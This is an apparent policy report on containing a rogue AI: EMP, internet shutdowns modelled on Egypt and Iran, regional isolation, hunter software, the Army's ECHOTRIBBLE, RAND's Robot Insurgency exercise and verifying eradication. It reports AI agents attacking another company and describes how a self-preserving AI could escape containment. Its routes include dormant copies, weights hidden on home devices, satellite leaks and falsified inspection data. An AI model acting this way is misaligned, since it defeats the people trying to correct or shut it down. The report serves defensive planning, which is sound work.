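The best argument for keeping EMP available is that few other measures would let one country act so quickly over so wide an area. The country wouldn't need cooperation from the computers' owners, and the AI couldn't patch its software to stop the pulse. Vermeer can imagine using EMP as a last resort, especially against an AI that also controlled many robots or other machines. If humanity would otherwise die out, even a small chance of stopping the AI might justify terrible damage.

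That argument requires officials to be nearly certain about the threat, and to believe that the attack would weaken the AI more than it weakened them. They might have little basis for either judgment. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to identify the agents behind a single break-in, even though they had good records and no power cuts.

Vermeer argues that authorities who can identify specific targets would probably have better options than EMP, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a whole region. He doubts that EMP is viable at all. Perhaps its most plausible use would be against an AI confined to unidentified buildings in a known region whose government refused to switch off the grid. The pulse could start a nuclear war if that government had nuclear weapons, and if it didn't, the United States could black out the region by bombing its power stations with conventional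 weapons.

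## Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet might cut a rogue AI's copies off from one another even if nobody can locate them. A disconnected copy could not coordinate with the rest, send its weights to new machines or break into a company on another continent. Like an EMP attack, a shutdown would not require a list of targets, but it would do far less permanent damage. Vermeer doubts that the United States could shut down the internet by itself.

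The internet consists of separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, whose owners agree to exchange traffic. The owners include phone companies, universities, cloud providers and governments. The internet has hubs, so it falls between Baran's decentralised and distributed types, but traffic can usually take another route if a hub is lost. Vermeer considered disrupting the internet at three layers: the system that sets routes between networks, the system that translates names into addresses, and the buildings and cables where networks physically connect.

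### Routes between networks

The operator of each network announces to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass this on to their own neighbours. Data then follow the best available route. A few very large backbone providers, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. Vermeer expects that nearly the entire internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once.

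No government controls enough Tier 1 providers to shut down the internet. Engineers designed the routing system to let networks join and set their own policies without central approval, so no central authority can switch it off. Nobody publishes an official list of Tier 1 providers, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. The US government would have to persuade or coerce many foreign companies at once. If only the American providers complied, it might be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the internet.

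Many operators also have monitoring systems to catch accidental route losses, and these could treat a mass withdrawal as a fault and automatically reverse it. Smaller networks often connect directly to one another. Vermeer considers it especially unrealistic to assume that a highly capable AI could not set up new routes through machines it already controlled.

### Names and addresses

Computers contact one another by numerical address. The domain name system lets people use names instead, and a lookup with no cached records begins at one of 13 root servers, which directs it to the records for endings such as .com. Twelve organisations operate the root servers, nine of them based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government would therefore have more influence over this system than over routing, and Vermeer thinks it may be the easier layer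 to disrupt.

Nearly 2,000 machines around the world do the work of the 13 root servers. Many other computers store the answers to earlier lookups, mainly to save time. These stored answers would also keep most domain names working for about a day after the root servers went down.

The AI could use that day to save the addresses it needed, and a capable one might never have relied on domain names. Conficker's defenders succeeded by blocking the domain names where the worm looked for orders, but Sality's bots passed orders directly to one another. Losing domain names might hurt the pursuers more than the AI, because people depend on them much more than software does.

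### Exchange points and cables

Internet exchange points are sites where many companies physically connect their networks. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 active exchanges and another of more than 1,000 with at least two networks connected. Undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025.

A few places handle a very large share of internet traffic, including exchanges in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo. Vermeer expects that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges, along with key groups of undersea cables, would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The rest would continue over smaller exchanges, satellites and private links. Many companies create this redundancy as they add cables and connections for cheaper or more reliable paths, and each addition makes the internet harder to shut down.

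Private links are a particular problem when the enemy is an AI. Large technology companies often connect their networks directly, bypassing the public exchanges, and some have their own undersea cables. Some of these companies also own most of the world's AI chips, so the machines best suited to running a large model may be among the last to lose their connections to one another.

Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country. Vermeer considers this infeasible unless the infrastructure's owners first rebuild it to allow quick disconnection.

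### Egypt's five days offline

Nobody controls the whole internet, but a government can control its own borders, and individual countries have managed to disconnect themselves. On the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered a complete internet shutdown. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reconstructs what happened. Outside networks had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses at 20:00 GMT and to 176 by 23:30. The routes to about 2,500 of the blocks disappeared within 20 minutes.

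Egypt could shut down its internet quickly because a few companies, dominated by the state, handled its international connections. Most or all of its undersea circuits led to a single exchange, which the state telecommunications company controlled.

One provider, which CircleID (2011) identified as Noor, stayed online at first, possibly because its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. It lost its connection on 31 January. According to Lantern's summary of measurements by Dainotti and colleagues, 1% of test messages to Egyptian addresses received a reply during the blackout, compared with 16–17% on normal days.

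The routes came back on 2 February. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the OECD estimated the lost output at $18 million a day and warned that the long-term cost could be greater because foreign companies would trust Egypt's networks less. The protests continued, and Dainotti and colleagues suggest that the shutdown may have brought more people onto the streets.

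### Iran's 87 days

Iran has gone much further. It cut itself off in January 2026 during protests, and again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. According to CP24's *Iran internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026), by 5 April the monitoring group NetBlocks was calling the second shutdown the longest nationwide one on record, although some intermittent or regional shutdowns elsewhere had lasted longer. Iran's shutdown continued for another seven weeks.

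| Shutdown | Duration | Connection that remained | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Over five days | 6% of address blocks | One provider, until 31 January |
| Iran, June 2025 | About 12 days | About 10% of international traffic | Selected domestic services and partial access abroad |
| Iran, January 2026 | 10 to 20 days, depending on how one dates its end | Traffic near zero | A few privileged connections |
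| Iran, February–May 2026 | 87 days | Well under 1% of traffic | Domestic network and some state infrastructure |

The traffic figure for the longest shutdown comes from Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) instead counted the Iranian machines visible from abroad. The count fell to between 10,000 and 11,000, about 1% of the roughly 935,000 visible in early January, before either of the year's shutdowns. On the worst day, only about 3,700 of the machines still counted were answering.

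Most of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, which discarded data at the border. It left the routes in place, so throughout the shutdown 80–88% of the country's address blocks looked reachable to anyone who monitored only the routing system.

Counting machines erred in the other direction, overstating how many were online. After each shutdown ended, the number visible in Iran rose to 3.6 times its normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of these machines did not exist, because equipment at the gateway was answering for addresses with no computer behind them. The same effect produced an apparent sevenfold recovery in the middle of the long shutdown, when almost nothing had changed. A government trying to isolate a rogue AI would need several independent kinds of measurement to know whether it had succeeded, and even then it could not easily see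 what was happening inside a disconnected country.

Iran's government had spent years building a domestic network, and AFP's *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that it worked throughout the war. SBS (2026) describes the network as slow, with a few basic services and access to state-controlled news and messaging. NetBlocks' director told The National (2026) that a decade of practice had made Iran unusually proficient at shutdowns, and that only Myanmar was comparable. But a network that lets Iranians reach domestic websites would also let two copies of an AI in Tehran communicate.

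In January the government had initially cut much of the domestic network as well. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, by Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), reports that even landline calls became intermittent. Cutting the domestic network would isolate copies of an AI much more thoroughly, but it is much harder for a country to live with.

During its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran restricted internet access, which the government said was to deter Israeli cyberattacks. The Internet Society reports that the shutdown lasted 11 days and 22 hours. Aceto and colleagues report that international traffic fell by about 90%, yet millions of Iranians kept partial access to the outside world through tools that bypass censorship. Nobody has shown how many attacks the restrictions prevented, if any.

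### What a small leak allows

Satellite links can bypass a national gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka note that people got around the January shutdown using Starlink, a satellite internet service, and tools that pass messages directly between devices. Governments can interfere with satellite links too, and Dainotti and colleagues found that Libya's 2011 shutdown disrupted satellite connections. But a foreign satellite company doesn't rely on the national gateway, so a global shutdown would also require its cooperation.

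How much a leak in an internet shutdown matters depends on what the AI sends through it. A copy with a satellite terminal that uploads 20 megabits a second would need nearly five days to send the terabyte of weights for a model like Mistral Large 4. But a page of text is only about three kilobytes, so the same terminal could send some 800 pages a second. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. If each had been a page long, the terminal could have sent them all in about a minute and a half.

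A leaky shutdown would therefore do much more to slow the spread of large models than to stop existing copies from coordinating. The effect on the spread of small models would fall in between, since a 14-gigabyte file would take about an hour and a half over the same link.

An AI with copies in several countries would also keep working wherever the shutdown did not reach. ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, stayed visible throughout the long shutdown mostly because sites outside Iran were responding to traffic on its behalf.

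### Copies that keep running

Disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't turn it off. During Egypt's blackout, some machines infected with Conficker kept scanning for new victims. Dainotti and colleagues could detect them because a few networks could still send data out but not receive it. Other infected machines apparently belonged to a botnet whose operator began a worldwide scan on 31 January. The Egyptian bots could not receive the order, but they joined the scan once the country reconnected.

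A rogue AI's copies might behave like either kind of infection. Some could carry on with the instructions and tools they already had, and others might wait for contact. Copies in the same data centre could still work together at full speed over its internal network. The shutdown would help by stopping the copies from attacking distant systems, since the July agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a connection to it. But it would only contain the AI, as Vermeer acknowledges, and somebody would still have to remove every copy.

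Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, makes this the centre of his plan for such emergencies. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, and warns that lifting containment before the threat is neutralised would return everyone almost to where they started. A hostile AI could prepare for a shutdown by leaving dormant copies to restart when connections returned. Keeping the network down indefinitely or replacing the hardware could prevent that, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

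A shutdown would also deprive the people hunting the copies of their usual tools. Botnet takedowns have depended on registries, hosting companies, police and security firms sharing information across borders. German police removed Emotet by sending an update to infected machines, which is impossible if the machines are offline. Owners who manage their servers remotely would have to send someone to the building. Task Force 714 succeeded in Iraq partly because analysts passed on leads while they were still useful, but during a shutdown the hunters would have to send theirs by courier or radio.

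They would also have to work quickly, because the economy would shrink while the internet was off. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives an older estimate of $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country. For the United States, that is about $800 million a day, or roughly 1% of daily output. This seems far too low for a country whose payments, deliveries and factories now depend on constant connections, and it leaves out the deaths that might follow if emergency services or hospitals failed.

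There is little evidence on how much Iran's shutdown cost. Briefly's *Frustration grows as Iran's wartime internet shutdown breaks grim record* (2026), a summary of an Al Jazeera report, mentions direct losses of tens of millions of dollars a day. Even at $20 million a day, 87 days of shutdown would cost about $1.7 billion. The losses continued after the government announced that access was returning. Cloudflare found that traffic on 26 May peaked at 40% of the year's highest level, and ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) described connections on 5 June as still extremely slow and restricted.

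### Isolation prepared in advance

A more promising approach is to divide the internet into parts and disconnect only some of them. Gruetzemacher wants countries to build this ability before they need it and agree on how they would separate their networks across borders. He compares it to the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, he favours automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset. Against a hostile AI, he would have officials escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

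Isolating regions from one another could greatly improve the odds of eradication, because copies of the AI in one region could no longer spread back into another. Suppose investigators have to clear ten regions and have an 80% chance of clearing each one per attempt. If the regions stay connected, a single failure can undo all the successes, so investigators have to clear all ten in the same round. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and three attempts raise it to only 29%. If the regions are isolated, those already cleared stay clear, and investigators need to repeat only the failures. After three rounds, each region has a 99.2% chance of being clear, and the chance that all ten are clear is 92%.

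This assumes that investigators can tell when a region is clear, which may be the hardest part, and that nobody carries a drive across a border. Each region would also need enough internal communications for the search to continue. Iran shows that a country can keep some services running for months behind a closed gateway if it has built domestic systems beforehand. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

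Even a well-prepared government would struggle to shut down the internet quickly enough. Iran's January shutdown took more than two hours to stop almost all traffic, although the state controlled the main gateway and had shut down the internet before. In Palisade's demonstration, an AI agent took only slightly longer to reach three more countries. A government that waited nine days for attribution, as Hugging Face had to, could find copies already running both inside the country and abroad.

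Governments or attackers could also misuse the same switches. Iran's January shutdown coincided with a crackdown in which, SBS reports, thousands of people died. A democracy that built a national cut-off would leave it to every later government, and a hostile state or the AI itself might find a way to trigger it. Gruetzemacher wants the mechanism to disconnect by default if somebody tampers with it, which is sensible against a rogue AI but would help an attacker who wanted to take the country offline.

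Cutting off only the large data centres that hold AI chips would avoid much of this danger. Their owners are known, the number of sites is manageable, and a government could not silence a protest by disconnecting them. Providers would have to install separate connections beforehand for hospitals and banks that rent computers in the same buildings. This would miss small models on gaming computers, but it would confine the copies of a large model to the data centres, where engineers could most easily find them.

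## Software sent to hunt a rogue AI

Engineers can search a few hundred data centres by hand, but they can't visit every computer that might hold a copy of the AI. Software could reach those computers as fast as the AI does, and in principle it could delete a copy while leaving the rest of the machine alone. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls it highly speculative. He describes "digital vermin" that would compete with the AI for computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and remove its copies.

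### Digital vermin

Digital vermin are programs that copy themselves, act collectively and adapt to new kinds of computer. Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND, came up with the idea and originally imagined them escaping from a simulation into real machines. Vermeer would release them deliberately, as someone might introduce a pest into an ecosystem that another species was taking over. They would spread as widely as possible and keep computers busy with useless calculations. Criminals already do something similar when they hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency.

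The vermin would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes this is practical, because the rogue AI would presumably be able to do it already. He is less sure that the vermin could change fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he treats this as optional, since the AI might find the switch and use it first.

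Vermin could keep a large model off a server without taking over the whole machine. The 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 barely fits on a standard server, so a program that had already filled 7% of the memory would stop the model from loading. The AI could switch to the 4-bit version, and the vermin would then need to fill more than half of the memory. They could slow a copy that was already running but not remove it, so at best they would contain the AI.

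The vermin would mostly harm bystanders. If a thousand of the world's roughly 875,000 suitable servers held copies of the AI and the vermin spread evenly across all 875,000, nearly 99.9% of the lost computing power would come from servers that held no copy.

The kill switch might also fail. If one program in a million had a change that disabled its switch, pressing the button would remove all the others and leave that one free to multiply, as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. Hintze pointed out that identical copies of a rogue AI can't evolve like this, but the vermin could, because they need variation to do their job.

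### The hunter's dilemma

A hunter/killer AI would also have to break into computers and stay there. It would have to defeat an enemy that adapts and may have a great deal of computing power, and it would have to remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer is not sure that anyone could build a hunter that was both strong enough and safe enough. His reasoning comes down to three premises:

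- The hunter must match the rogue AI's abilities, or the copies will evade or disable it.
- To match them, it may need the same freedom to act without human approval.
- People could lose control of an AI with that much ability and freedom, as they already have with the rogue AI.

If all three are true, a hunter capable of defeating a rogue AI could go rogue itself. Gruetzemacher agrees that an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunts.

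Both sides of this dilemma appeared on a small scale after the July attack. Restrictions on commercial models kept them from helping Hugging Face's investigators, and METR had to rely on one of the models it was investigating. For a government in a hurry, the best available model for the hunt might likewise be the one that had gone rogue.

Vermeer replies that the hunter could have far more computing power. A rogue AI might have to scavenge for hardware on scattered devices and fight their defences, while the hunter could use whole data centres with the owners' permission. This advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. For example, a thousand copies of a rogue model the size of Mistral Large 4 would occupy 8,000 chips. If governments gave the hunter 1% of a world total of 30 million H100-equivalents, it would have 300,000, or nearly 40 times as many.

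This argument depends on ability rising with computing power, as Vermeer acknowledges, and on the rogue AI being short of computing power. The OpenAI agents in July weren't, because they were running on OpenAI's own systems. Extra computing power also helps more with finding most of the copies than with finding the last one, which might be a file on an unplugged drive.

The claim that hunting software needs as much freedom as the AI it hunts seems too strong for large models. If a person took five minutes to approve each removal, they could still stop a large copy, which would need hours to escape over a connection of one gigabit a second, but a 14-gigabyte model could leave in under two minutes. Many small copies would also require a large staff, since 100,000 approvals a day would occupy more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts.

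The hunter could run in a few government data centres, without copying itself onto other people's computers, and act elsewhere through small programs that contain no AI. Its operators could then stop it by switching off those data centres. A hunter able to beat a rogue AI might also be able to escape from its data centre, but it would not start out with copies all over the world.

A hunter of this kind would need a working network, so the timing matters. In Vermeer's layered plan, governments use the hunter first and then shut down the internet to stop surviving copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI before sending in the hunter, because the hunter can't immediately cut off the power, chips or connections that the AI relies on. His order makes more sense against copies that double every day. But a remote hunter couldn't reach offline machines,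 so his order would work best if governments had split the internet into isolated regions and ran a separate hunter inside each.

### The worm that removed another worm

Somebody has already released self-spreading software to remove other self-spreading software. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. About a week later an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

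Welchia removed Blaster from machines it reached, but each computer it infected checked huge numbers of addresses for others to infect, and the traffic swamped networks. Air Canada had check-in problems and flight delays. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost the use of much of their shared network. In September, the State Department's system for screening visa applicants went down for several hours.

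Welchia had a much easier opponent than a hunter/killer AI would have. Blaster couldn't fight back, and it left open the flaw it had used to get in. Vermeer notes that his vermin could get in only if the rogue AI had not secured its machines against them.

Welchia's author programmed the worm to delete itself in 2004, but that February a new version appeared that removed a different worm, Mydoom. Once a hunter program is released, other people or a rogue AI could also study and change a copy of it.

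Most of Welchia's damage came from the way it spread, which is a good reason to prefer a hunter that doesn't copy itself. Police removed Emotet with an update sent only to computers already contacting the servers they had seized, so the update did not have to search the internet for other infected machines. But a rogue AI's copies might not report to any server that police could seize, so somebody would first have to find them.

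### What the US Army is building

The US Army is developing agents with some of the abilities needed to hunt a rogue AI, though nobody has reported that an army is building software for that purpose. The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme comes closest to Vermeer's hunter. It would produce agents that move through computer networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. According to documents obtained by Biddle (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026), the programme focuses mainly on offensive missions, and neutralising a target can mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

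The agents would work with "minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. Operators could set in advance what the agents should attack and where. The agents would then report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when they had finished. An Army slide shows an agent on a laptop copying itself for three other kinds of device.

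The programme is still at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reports that companies submitted 65 proposals and that the Army and its nonprofit partner chose one on 8 October, without naming the company. In the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, after roughly six months' work. That date was probably unrealistic, because the contract was still to come in October. Nobody appears to have reported a delivery.

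Critics worry about what the agents would do while pursuing their targets. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that ordering autonomous systems to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous", and pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked the wrong targets. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asks whether an agent might disable an American water utility because the enemy had been using its computers. William Marcellino of RAND says the military trusts a 19-year-old marine with a loaded weapon because the marine knows enough about the world to recognise when not to fire, and that current public AI lacks this judgment. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

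Anyone hunting a rogue AI would regularly face the problem in Anderson's example, because the AI's copies and tools would mostly be on innocent people's computers. Hunting software instructed to disable the source of the July attack might well have destroyed the other victim's machine at Modal.

Army Cyber Command's other, more cautious effort is Task Force Lexington, which began work in April and consists of about ten people who develop and train agents, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. They train each agent to do the job of a human specialist, such as a data engineer, and plan to build a team of agents to protect networks. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the agents practise in an isolated environment before working on the Army's own network, and that the command plans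 to loosen their restrictions gradually. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that so far none of the agents had strayed.

The Lexington agents' duties include hunting for intruders, but they do so inside the Defense Department's network. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes Eubank as saying that humans are responsible for all the risk. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, he told an audience on 12 October that all current work had a human in the loop. Four days earlier, his command had picked a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, which requires as little human oversight as possible. His statement was consistent with that selection because ECHOTRIBBLE was not yet in use, but the selection suggests that the Army's caution may not last.

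Project Griffin is purely defensive, and its purpose is the closest of the three to responding to a rogue AI. It grew out of an April exercise in which technology executives and officials worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). AFCEA reports that the Army asked 14 companies how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. The Army wants agents that can act against intruders on its networks before a human operator can respond. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports a total of $2.6 million for the pilot, shared between Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology.

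The Army says its existing monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. That could be very useful against ordinary intruders, but if the same rate applied separately to each of a thousand attacks, about a hundred would go unnoticed. An Army official also told DefenseScoop and others that poorly secured agents would give attackers more to attack. A rogue AI that captured a hunting agent might gain the agent's tools and its access to the networks it was protecting.

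Griffin's agents would have the network owner's permission, which avoids the worst legal and practical problems of hunting. But being limited to networks where they have permission makes them of little use against copies on a rented server in another country. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents might be able to reach such a server, but their commanders would have very little evidence of what the agents had done there.

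### Proving that the last copy is gone

A hunter that deletes its target, reports as little as possible and then erases itself may help secrecy, but it makes damage assessment very difficult. Aircrews overcounted their Scud kills in 1991, but even they brought back gun-camera images for analysts to check. A hunter would need to keep detailed records and preserve a sample of what it deleted. Investigators would have to compare those records with the machines themselves, because the rogue AI might have falsified what the hunter saw.

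Waiting to see whether anything happens would prove little, according to Gruetzemacher, who leaves methods of verification to later research. A copy that had survived containment would probably keep quiet, and officials would be strongly tempted to restore the networks. The AI might also have hidden its weights among many home devices before the shutdown and set an ordinary program to restart it once the news suggested that the emergency was over. Until then, no AI would be running for anyone to detect.

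Silence is weaker evidence that the AI is gone when a surviving copy is less likely to reveal itself. Suppose officials initially put the chance that a copy survives at 50%, and a surviving copy would reveal itself within a month with probability *d*. After a silent month, the chance that a copy survives is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is about 5% if *d* is 95%, but 44% if the AI is hiding and *d* is only 20%. If the copy is waiting for the networks to return, *d* is zero while they are down, so officials learn nothing by waiting.

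Inspecting machines gives better evidence, but not proof. If investigators examined a million computers chosen at random and found all of them clean, they could be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million were infected. Among a billion computers, as many as about 3,000 could still be infected. This holds only if inspections never miss a hidden file and owners hand over every drive.

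According to Gruetzemacher, replacing the computers and network equipment would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone, but governments would resist the expense and delay. As a rough estimate, replacing 875,000 large AI servers at $300,000 each would cost about $260 billion, and replacing a billion ordinary computers at $500 each would cost another $500 billion. These figures exclude network equipment and the income lost while people waited. Nvidia took about three years to ship the seven million chips in those servers. Factories might now work faster, but they depend on computers that would also need replacing.

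Even then, confidence would be only "nearly" complete, because people would want their files back, and any backup they copied to a new machine could contain the weights. Somebody might keep an old drive out of carelessness or because they wanted the AI to return. If the weights had ever been publicly available to download, the new machines could be running the same model within a day.

Safe recovery may therefore have to begin without proof that the AI has been eradicated. Gruetzemacher thinks containment is enough to start recovering, although recovery would be easier with the threat gone. He suggests that computers restart in a restricted "safe mode" for checks, and that AI data centres might need a version designed for these emergencies. He would judge a recovery partly by whether it left people able to respond again if something went wrong.

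One way to preserve that ability would be to start by restoring the services that could help the AI least. Hospitals, payments and ordinary home connections could come back before the large AI servers, whose owners would switch them on a few at a time while inspectors checked what was running. Inspectors would have under a million large servers to watch, whereas the weights could be on any of several billion disks. A small model could still restart unnoticed on a gaming computer, and a large one might run very slowly across many home machines.

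## A simulated crisis: RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Before a government could use hunting software, internet shutdowns or power cuts against a rogue AI, it would have to know that it was fighting one. In spring 2025, RAND researchers began an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which they asked officials and analysts what they would do before they knew this. The researchers held four runs over two months and described them that October in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

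Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players, about 50 in all, played the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise largely unchanged.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have no known motive and do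 not communicate.

### Confront China or call it

In every run the players argued about who had attacked, because their preferred response depended on it.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
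| A rogue AI | Lock down networks before the agents spread further | Partner, needed at once |

The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on securing both countries' networks. The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, and a wrong choice could have severe consequences.

How sure officials should be before confronting China can be estimated with a calculation that is not part of the exercise. Suppose they think China is responsible with probability *p* and that otherwise an AI is. If wrongly confronting China would do harm *A* and wrongly cooperating with it would do harm *B*, confrontation does less harm on average only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If a mistaken confrontation would be ten times as harmful as mistaken cooperation, which seems plausible between nuclear powers, officials should want to be more than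 about 91% sure.

They might not wait that long. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. Waiting would also give an AI attacker time to copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, there would be 512 times as many after nine days, the time it took to identify the agents behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026.

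The exercise made attribution easier than it would be in reality, because the players were simply told in the second turn who was responsible. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says attributing cyberattacks is difficult but not impossible. Officials compare the victim's evidence with what other agencies and companies know, then make a claim with a stated level of confidence. AI could make attribution harder. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that an attacker could use it to produce disinformation about who was responsible.

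Identifying the model would not show who was responsible either. Small Wars Journal lists Frontier Security among the organisations that reported possible rogue AI behaviour in 2026. Frontier Security was using a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, so anyone who traced such an incident only to the model might have blamed China.

The players also wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Just Security draws this distinction about the July incident, since OpenAI never intended its models to attack another company. If those agents had shut down a hospital in Shanghai instead, the Chinese government would have had to make the same judgment about the United States, with evidence pointing to an American model on American servers.

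### What to do before knowing

The players identified some steps that they thought were right whoever was responsible, and called them "no-regret" options. These were to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

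These steps depend on where the damage is or might be, which officials can learn sooner than who caused it. Although they are called "no-regret", they can still do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off its other customers even if the suspicion is wrong, and officials may have no quick legal way to do it. The players asked for better estimates of how emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

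Players were also unsure how to carry out these steps. They doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines selectively, or that it knew which ones were in use. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, including some abroad. Some players suggested building in physical off switches, since an AI that had taken over a robot's software could ignore a remote command. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

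The government also had no quick way to capture and analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and many of the experts it would need work for private companies. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. Players in every run wanted clean backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China that both governments were used to before a crisis began.

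Once players in all four runs knew the enemy was an AI, they wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using EMP weapons, although Vermeer, who helped design the exercise, doubts that EMP is viable. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far.

Some participants wanted a form of civil defence in which members of the public might destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

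### How far to trust the result

Seventeen of the players were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in one run to one official and 11 analysts in another. RAND invited people largely for their work on AI or national security, or on someone's recommendation. Smith and colleagues do not report the officials' views separately, so readers cannot tell whether people with experience of real crises chose differently.

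RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn could not stop the agents from spreading before the second. Nobody determined whether the players' counterattacks would have succeeded. The researchers emphasised loss of control because the harm could be very large, so the scenario is not evidence that such an attack is likely. No such attack occurred in late 2025 or early 2026, when the scenario was set.

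The main finding is more reliable than the small sample suggests, because the conflict between fighting China and working with it does not depend on who took part. The list of missing capabilities is weaker evidence, since it records what participants thought of in two hours. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and have considered repeating the exercise with rapid attribution available to see how much it would help.

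### Threats and bargains

The players wanted options for deterring China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Deterring the AI itself would be a different problem, and Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that it may not make sense to try.

Deterrence requires an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. Generous and colleagues argue that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work on states. Sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

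But they also describe this AI as "self-preserving", and an AI that wants to keep running has something to lose. An AI that only wants to finish a task does too, because it needs chips, money and access to other people's machines. A government could in principle threaten to take these away, or offer some of them in return for restraint. This could influence even an AI that feels no fear, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others and expects its behaviour to affect which one it gets.

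Suppose an attack would gain the AI *G*, and the AI believes it would be punished with probability *q* and lose *L* if it were. The threat of punishment deters it only if *qL* is greater than *G*. Running many copies reduces both *q* and *L*, since pursuers may not find a given copy and losing one hardly matters to the rest. A threat to switch off most of the world's AI servers would make *L* much larger, but the AI might doubt that people would do this to themselves.

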